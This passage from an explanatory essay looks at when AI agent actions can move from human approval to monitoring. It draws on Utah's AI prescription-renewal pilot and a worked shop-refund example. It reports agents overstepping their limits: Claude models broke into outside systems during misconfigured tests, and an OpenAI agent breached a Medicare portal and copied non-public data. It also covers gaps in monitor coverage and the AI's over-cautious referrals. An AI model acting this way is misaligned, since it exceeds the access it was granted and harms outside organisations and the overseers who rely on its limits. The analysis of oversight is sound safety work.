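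The first stage is therefore a fairly weak filter. An AI whose renewals doctors would reject 2 per cent of the time in the long run still has a 44 per cent chance of passing. The same AI has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing the second stage, but by the end of that stage the pharmacy has received about 20 renewals that a doctor would have stopped. That may be tolerable for most antidepressant renewals. The state could reduce the number by requiring 1,000 reviews before any renewal is sent, though this would take more of the doctors' time.

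The handover to a clinician may also be slow. Urgent reviews are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If that counts only office hours, it could mean three working days, a long wait for someone who has just mentioned suicide.

### Doctronic's results so far

The first results came in the spring, about three months after the service began. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page of updates on the pilot, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because the pilot would measure most of them in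 later phases.

An outside team had also tried to trick the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. But someone who lies to get a medicine isn't a typical user, and, as with refund fraud, such attempts may increase under monitoring.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes figures the state published in May from the pilot's first months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time.

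The 97 per cent figure is biased upward. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate. If second doctors had also checked the approved renewals and objected to 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in only about 83 per cent of cases.

Neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's first threshold. But doctors often disagree with each other too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, a competent doctor might also fail a 98 per cent test. Whether a company passes may then depend less on its AI than on what it counts as a disagreement. A regulatory agreement should therefore define disagreement as carefully as it sets the percentage.

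The AI sent the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor. Reviewers thought it was right to do so in 69 per cent of them and overly cautious in the other 31 per cent, or nearly 9 per cent of all requests. Excessive caution can cause harm, since a patient may run out of tablets while waiting. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be reasonable, but the extra renewals would come from the cases the AI now refers to doctors, which the 97 per cent figure doesn't cover.

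The most recent data cover January to September. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there was a safety concern and both doctors disagreed with the AI.

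If doctors reviewed nearly all of the completed renewals, the 13 cases are a little over 2 per cent of them. That rate would exceed Legion's limit even without the cases in which only one doctor objected. Doctors were reviewing renewals before the pharmacy received them, so the figure doesn't mean that 13 patients were harmed.

The AI completed about a quarter of requests, far below the 72 per cent it recommended for renewal in May. The two figures may be percentages of different totals, because a request can also fail when a patient's identity or prescription can't be confirmed. Either way, the pilot has produced much less evidence than you would expect from the number of requests.

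### Which phase the pilot has reached

Doctronic was still in phase one in July. That month, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare also described the pilot as in its first phase, seven months after it began.

The October data suggest that most of the listed medicines, and possibly all of them, still needed human approval at the end of September. The contract sorts the medicines into at least nine classes. If these are the groups in the amended rule, and only renewals that the AI completed count, then fewer than 600 renewals counted by that date, so at most two groups could have reached the threshold of 250.

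At that pace, nine groups would need nearly three years to reach 250 renewals each, even if patients spread their requests evenly. Requests will be uneven because the list has only a few blood thinners but dozens of medicines for pain and inflammation. State law allows a pilot to run for one year, with up to two one-year extensions. The first year ended in October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to continue. In November, Nonalgorithmic was still describing the service as available.

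This slow progress doesn't mean the rule has failed. If the state had kept the original total of 250 patients, it could have been asked to move every medicine to monitoring based on a few hundred cases.

### Why agreement with doctors isn't the same as patient safety

Doctronic's reviewers see the information the AI has gathered. The 97 per cent figure means that a doctor found the renewal appropriate based on that information. If something important is missing, the doctor and the AI can both be wrong and still count as agreeing.

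Patients taking levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, or sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, need regular blood tests to check that the medicine and dose still suit them. Under the contract, the AI asks whether the patient has completed the appropriate tests. A patient may truthfully answer yes without knowing that the result calls for a lower dose.

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues raised this problem in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that they found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They add that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". In a June letter to the chair of the state's medical board, the American College of Physicians also argued that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

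The state had already considered requiring access to patients' records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argued against it in May, partly on the basis of what information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions elsewhere. Doctronic's proposal also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. This comparison is fair, because the AI doesn't have to be better than an ideal appointment that most patients never get. But a patient's usual doctor often has the patient's last test results on file even when they don't speak. The slides for the medical board list improved requirements for electronic records among the changes to the pilot, so the state appears to have accepted part of the criticism.

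Like the correction rates in the promotion rules, agreement rates don't measure how serious each disagreement is. Doctronic's risk ratings help with this, but the company assigned them itself.

The doctors seem to have been paying attention. They questioned 9 per cent of the AI's recommendations and told the company that many of its referrals were unnecessary, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were approving out of habit. But the contract doesn't require planted tests, so the state can't tell what share of unsafe renewals the doctors catch.

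The company also says there have been no adverse events. Even if patients reported every harm, seeing none in 600 renewals would be consistent with a harm rate as high as one in 200. Some harms would take weeks to appear, and a patient who feels dizzy may never connect the dizziness with a renewal that took a minute.

A better test would resemble the supervisor's investigation of the shop's refunds. Doctors who don't work for Doctronic would take a random sample of renewals, read each patient's full record and decide without seeing the AI's recommendation. Someone would contact the patients after 90 days. Ten volunteer clinicians are carrying out the state's own review, which is a step towards this. The JAMA Health Forum article had criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot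 Program*.

### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. They warned that side effects and drug interactions can make automatic renewal risky. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months.

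The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) rejected the demand for immediate suspension because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. It described the agreement as a controlled test of whether the AI is safe enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules. The physician review in phase one is a good answer to that demand, but it doesn't address the concern about phase two, which removes the physician's approval. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group that receives new proposals before the state approves them.

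It is harder for a working group to settle who is responsible for a renewal. The state emphasises that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that professional licensing standards still apply. But in the contract, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient and is only the named prescriber. This largely protects the doctor from being disciplined by the regulator for the renewal.

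The contract preserves her right to sue, and the company has malpractice insurance. But Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and disclaim any doctor–patient relationship. The contract also exempts the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, which could make a mistake harder to prove. The state now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

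A higher agreement rate wouldn't settle who is responsible for a wrong renewal. The state needs to decide that before it removes the doctor's approval.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah launched more pilots, including ones for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, which KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes as the first state-regulated route for an AI to issue initial prescriptions.

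| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 common medicines | Renews psychiatric medicines | Diagnoses acne and prescribes treatments for the skin |
| Review before sending | A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each group | A doctor reviews the first 250 requests | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
| Condition for moving on | The state's approval, with no set agreement rate | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, and no missed hard stops |
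| Review after sending | All of the next 1,000 patients' renewals | All of the next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly reviews |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

Doctronic's results offer little support for letting an AI make first prescriptions. When a patient renews a medicine, a doctor has already diagnosed her and chosen the treatment, whereas Nolla's AI has to decide what the spots on a patient's face are. Nolla's AI also comes from a different company, and the renewal pilot hadn't yet shown how even Doctronic's AI performs without human approval.

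The state didn't need strong evidence to begin, though, because the new pilot starts with more human approval than the old one. The possible harm is also smaller, because the AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. It must turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Starting a low-risk action under human approval is a sensible way to collect evidence about it.

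The 95 per cent agreement threshold for Nolla to move to the next stage is surprisingly loose. In 250 cases it would allow 12 disagreements, which puts the upper bound on the true disagreement rate at nearly 8 per cent, about twice what Legion's first stage allows for a simpler decision. The state may have set a lower threshold because a wrong skin cream does less harm than a wrong antidepressant, or because doctors disagree more about diagnoses.

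The ban on missed hard stops is the better safeguard, since it separates dangerous mistakes from differences of opinion. But testing it requires enough patients who should trigger a hard stop. If only 20 of several hundred patients were pregnant or otherwise excluded, an AI that caught all 20 could still miss as many as one in seven such patients in the long run. The outside evaluators could make up the shortfall by submitting several hundred invented patients who should be refused and counting how many get a prescription.

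## What must monitoring catch, and when should approval return?

When a group of medicines in Utah's pilot reaches phase two, doctors will review each renewal only after the AI has sent it to the pharmacy. That review protects a patient from a mistake only if a doctor finds it and someone stops it before the medicine does lasting harm. The same condition applies to every action under monitoring.

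### Finding a mistake in time

The shop's manager can compare how long it takes to notice and stop a mistake with how long the harm takes to become irreversible. For the shop, plausible times might be:

| Mistake | When the harm becomes final | When monitoring finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 refund to a thief | When the thief withdraws the money, perhaps two hours later | Within seconds if a program compares bank accounts, or on Friday if a supervisor reads a sample |
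| An email saying that a kettle with a frayed cable is safe | When the customer plugs it in, perhaps that evening | Within a minute if a program looks for safety advice, or on Friday |
| A return period of 3 days instead of 30 | When a customer throws away a broken kettle, perhaps four days after buying it | Within an hour if a program compares settings with the shop's policy, or after weeks if the shop relies on complaints |

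A weekly Friday review comes, on average, three and a half days after a mistake made at a random moment. That is too slow for the refund and the email, and barely fast enough for the setting. The review may still show that the agent pays thieves, which helps prevent the next theft.

An email can cause harm some time after the agent sends it. A supervisor who spots the kettle advice within an hour can phone the customer before she plugs the kettle in. If the email had instead disclosed another customer's address, the harm would be final once she read it, and only a delay before sending could help.

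Whoever receives the alarm also has to be able to act on it. If it goes off at three in the morning and reaches an employee who can't pause refunds, the thief can keep stealing until that employee finds someone who can. The manager can measure this delay by triggering a test alarm at an inconvenient hour and timing how long refunds take to stop.

### What a sample will miss

Suppose a supervisor checks a random share s of the agent's refunds. The chance that any one bad refund escapes the sample is 1 − s. If there are k bad refunds, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance that the supervisor sees at least one is:

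> 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

At 10 per cent sampling, the agent has to make 29 bad refunds before the supervisor has a 95 per cent chance of having seen one. A larger sample shortens the wait:

| Share checked | Refunds checked a day | Bad refunds needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Amount paid out by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 59 | $2,360 |
| 10% | 6 | 29 | $1,160 |
| 25% | 15 | 11 | $440 |
| 50% | 30 | 5 | $200 |

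If the agent gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong, it makes 29 bad refunds in about 24 days. The shop can afford to lose the $1,160 they cost, especially if it recovers half. But if a single wrong action would be a disaster, a 10 per cent sample has only a 10 per cent chance of including that action, and a reviewer would see it only after the disaster had happened.

Thoroughly investigating six refunds a day, at five minutes each, takes half an hour. Approving all 60 at thirty seconds each takes just as long, so moving refunds to monitoring saves the shop no staff time at this sampling rate. It does spare customers the wait, which the manager valued at 75 cents a refund, or $45 a day.

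The formula assumes that the supervisor recognises every bad refund in the sample. If the supervisor recognises 80 per cent of them, 10 per cent sampling works like 8 per cent, and the number needed rises from 29 to 36. At the 13.6 per cent recognition rate of Anthropic's testers, it would be 219. The sample also has to be random, because a supervisor who reads the first six refunds every morning may never see a kind of fraud that happens at night.

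### When software should check everything

If its misses were random, a program that checks every refund and recognises only half of the bad ones would have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one of the first five bad refunds. It would do better than a careful supervisor who reads a tenth of all refunds, and it could raise the alarm within seconds. However, a program's misses are seldom random. If it can't recognise a certain kind of fraud, it may miss every case, whereas a supervisor who reads a random sample should find one eventually, so the shop has good reason to use both.

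The supervisor can also check a larger share of the riskier refunds. Suppose six of the 60 daily refunds go to newly added bank accounts, and these six account for 80 per cent of the bad refunds. If the supervisor checks four of them and two of the other 54, each bad refund has a 54 per cent chance of being checked. After four bad refunds, the supervisor has a 95 per cent chance of having caught at least one, with no extra work. But if the manager has misjudged the risk and all the bad refunds are among the ordinary ones, it takes 80 bad refunds to reach the same chance. The manager should therefore keep some checks on ordinary refunds, and increase them if they find more problems than expected.

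To find incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic scanned a complete set of transcripts and then looked more closely at the suspicious ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. All occurred during security tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found these four incidents and no others as serious. A random 10 per cent sample would have had a 66 per cent chance of missing all four.

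An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and found only three incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The first search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, so reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed the fourth incident.

A monitor can't catch anything in records it never receives. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Suppose a monitor receives 75 per cent of an agent's actions and recognises 80 per cent of the bad ones among them. It catches 60 per cent of all bad actions if they are spread evenly, but none if they are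 all in the quarter it doesn't receive. The shop can look for such gaps by comparing the number of refunds in the monitor's log with the number in the bank's records.

### Three months to report a breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament.

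OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw the message about a day and a half later, during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, three months after the breach itself. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it, as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

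The harm seems to have been limited, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. But monitoring did little to limit it, because the agent had copied the non-public data long before anyone noticed, and nobody could undo the copying. Faster reporting could still have reduced the risk of someone else finding the portal's weakness before the agency learned of it.

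OpenAI knew about the problem for more than a third of the 83 days before it sent its email. Better detection would not have shortened that part of the delay. An organisation whose agents can affect outsiders should decide in advance who will notify those outsiders and how soon, and keep the contact details of someone who can act.

### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. These distinctions are sensible because monitoring after the fact offers little protection against irreversible threats. The report rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous report, as the security blog ai.rud.is notes in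 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), gives the reviewers' best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

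The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do much harm, it may rise as they improve, even if the monitoring stays just as good. The shop's $3,000 daily limit on the agent's payouts is more durable because the payment system enforces it however capable the agent becomes. Planted tests can measure how well a supplier's monitoring works in the shop, so the manager shouldn't rely on the supplier's public account of it.

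### What should bring approval back

The decision to move an action from approval to monitoring depends on assumptions about the agent, its work and the monitor. Approval should return when any of those assumptions no longer holds, even if the agent hasn't caused any loss.

**The correction rate rises.** In the Digital Apprentice framework, Weber and Taneja demote a skill as soon as its correction rate exceeds a set limit. They suggest measuring the rate over a rolling window, which drops the oldest case whenever a new one arrives, so that a sudden decline shows up quickly. But once refunds are under monitoring, clerks no longer correct each one, and the only reliable corrections come from the supervisor's sample. At six refunds a day, that is 42 a week:

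| Approval returns if the week's sample contains | Agent wrong 1% of the time | Agent wrong 6.25% of the time (break-even) | Agent wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong refund | 34% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| At least two | 7% | 75% | 99.9% |
| At least three | 1% | 49% | 99% |

Two wrong refunds is a reasonable trigger for the shop to bring back approval. It would bring approval back needlessly three or four times a year for a good agent, but would probably detect an agent at the break-even rate within a fortnight. Any of the three triggers would quickly detect a collapse in performance.

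The correction rate can rise even when the agent hasn't got worse. If the shop changes its refund policy, the supervisor may start correcting an agent that is still following the old one. Weber and Taneja would have the agent learn from people's new decisions in that case, but would restore an earlier version if the agent itself had got worse. Once approval has returned, the manager can work out which case applies.

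**The inputs become unfamiliar.** An agent with a good record on kettles may start receiving claims for cookers bought on credit. Weber and Taneja also demote a skill when the measured difference between new and past inputs gets too high. For a single odd request, the shop could take the milder step of sending only that request to a clerk. If such requests became common, approval should return for the whole type.

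Approval should return when the model or a tool changes, and stay until the new version has been tested, because the old record no longer describes the agent. Podala Narasimha shows how software can detect one such change automatically. When someone approves an outside tool, the system stores a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's description. If the description changes, the code no longer matches, and the system cuts off the tool until a person has reviewed it.

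**A serious incident occurs.** One failure is enough to bring back approval for actions with a very low break-even rate. If an agent has wrongly deleted one important table in 1,000 deletions, its record can't show that it fails less than once in 90,000. The manager should also review other actions that share the same cause. An agent that paid a refund because of a forged email might also change an address because of one.

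**The monitor fails a planted test.** The agent may be working perfectly, but the shop no longer has reason to believe it would find out if the agent weren't. A monitor that raises no alarms looks the same whether nothing is wrong or it has stopped working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts content by risk. The gap was serious enough to worsen the company's assessment of some chemical and biological risks. The shop could submit one fake bad refund a day, which the payment system would never pay, and require approval again if the monitor raises no alarm.

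### Why demotion should be automatic

A day of unnecessary approval costs the shop $60. If an update makes the agent get half of its refunds wrong, or 30 a day, and clerks stop 80 per cent of them, approval saves $480 a day. The shop would therefore rather have several false alarms than let one real failure continue over a weekend because the head of customer service is away.

Automatic demotion also avoids relying on the person who signed the promotion, who may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake and can usually explain away two bad refunds. Under Weber and Taneja's rule, the system withdraws the agent's autonomy without human approval, but a person has to authorise restoring it after the agent has met the promotion conditions again.

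When an automated action fails a test, returning it to human approval can be the riskier choice. If a shop's agent is allowed to freeze suspicious refunds for two hours, making it wait for approval could let a thief collect more money. After a failed test, the system could instead alert the supervisor and shorten the freeze to half an hour. The manager has to choose the safer fallback for each action before it is needed.

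Demotion based on a weekly sample is also too slow for an agent that repeats a harmful action every minute. Podala Narasimha's circuit breaker for software repairs stops such an agent sooner, in any of three situations:

- The agent's repairs to the same object have failed repeatedly.
- The system has repeatedly refused the agent's requests.
- A change hasn't improved the signal that prompted it.

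The third condition is the most useful because it doesn't require judging whether the agent's reasoning was sound. If an agent restarts a program to reduce errors and the errors continue, the restart didn't work. Similarly, if the agent changes a setting to reduce complaints, the shop could check whether complaints fell. The condition is less useful for refunds, because someone who fraudulently obtains a $40 refund won't complain.

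A circuit breaker stops one task within minutes, whereas demotion changes the rule for every later action of that type. Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks is closer to a circuit breaker, because auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the shop's breaker trips several times in a week, that should trigger demotion.

Podala Narasimha also recommends a kill switch that staff have rehearsed. It revokes the agent's credentials, ends its sessions, shuts it down and isolates it from the network. Because the agent can act only through systems that check those credentials, revoking them stops it from acting even if its program keeps running. A company that adopts either mechanism should time its own rehearsals.

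### Keeping the rule from switching back and forth

Suppose the shop moves an agent to monitoring if it gets at most three refunds wrong in 300, and returns it to approval as soon as it gets four wrong in 300. An agent with a steady error rate of 1 per cent would fail about 35 per cent of the time by chance. It would keep moving between approval and monitoring though its error rate hadn't changed, and staff might start to ignore the switches.

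The shop can avoid this problem by promoting at three errors in 300 but demoting only at ten, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. The same agent would then fail in about one window in 1,000, while an agent at the break-even rate of 6.25 per cent would fail in about 99 per cent of windows. The demotion limit should be well above the promotion limit but below the break-even rate. If the two limits can't be far enough apart, the shop needs a larger sample or a smaller possible loss.

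Weber and Taneja use a rate over many outputs so that one ordinary mistake doesn't demote a skill. A rate suits small errors that vary by chance, but a serious incident should bring approval back the first time. A minimum period under approval also helps, since a newly demoted agent shouldn't regain its autonomy after a short run of good results.

### When nobody is left to approve

All of these rules assume that someone is available to approve actions again. A company that moved its agent from approval to monitoring two years ago may have given its reviewers other work or let them go. Those who remain may have forgotten how to judge a request. Weber and Taneja's seeded checks can show that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, but they don't solve a shortage of reviewers.

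Some evidence suggests that people lose skills when software takes over. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But the fall appeared within months, and the doctors were experienced.

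Results for pilots are more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 airline pilots. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Approving refunds depends almost entirely on that kind of judgement, so a former clerk may forget how to recognise a forged receipt while still remembering which button to press. Neither study involved people approving an AI agent's actions, and how quickly that skill fades is unknown.

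Staffing is a minor problem for the shop, because clerks need only half an hour a day if approval returns for all 60 daily refunds. A retailer with 6,000 refunds a day would need 50 hours, or seven full-time clerks. If it had kept only two, they could approve 1,920 a day, and the queue would grow by more than 4,000 a day. The retailer would then be under pressure to return to monitoring before anyone had fixed the agent.

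Keeping all seven clerks idle would cost $1,680 a day and cancel the saving in wages. It would be cheaper to give them other jobs and have each spend one day a month on refunds. At $30 an hour, that would cost $1,680 a month, compared with about $50,000 for having all seven approve refunds every day. On that day, each clerk could decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the agent's answers. Comparing the clerks' decisions with the agent's would also measure the agent's error rate, and mixing in planted requests would show how often the clerks make mistakes.

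An organization can keep fewer approvers in reserve if the action can wait. Customers can tolerate a few days' delay for a refund, and the retailer could lower the agent's daily cap while clerks handle the largest claims. A hospital can't leave urgent prescriptions in a queue for a week, so it needs enough qualified people on call from the day approval returns. It should count their cost when it first decides whether to move the action to monitoring, because it may not be able to afford them.

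The retailer can test the arrangement by bringing back approval for one ordinary day each quarter. If 4,000 refunds are still waiting when the clerks go home, the reserve is too small, and the manager can enlarge it before the agent fails.
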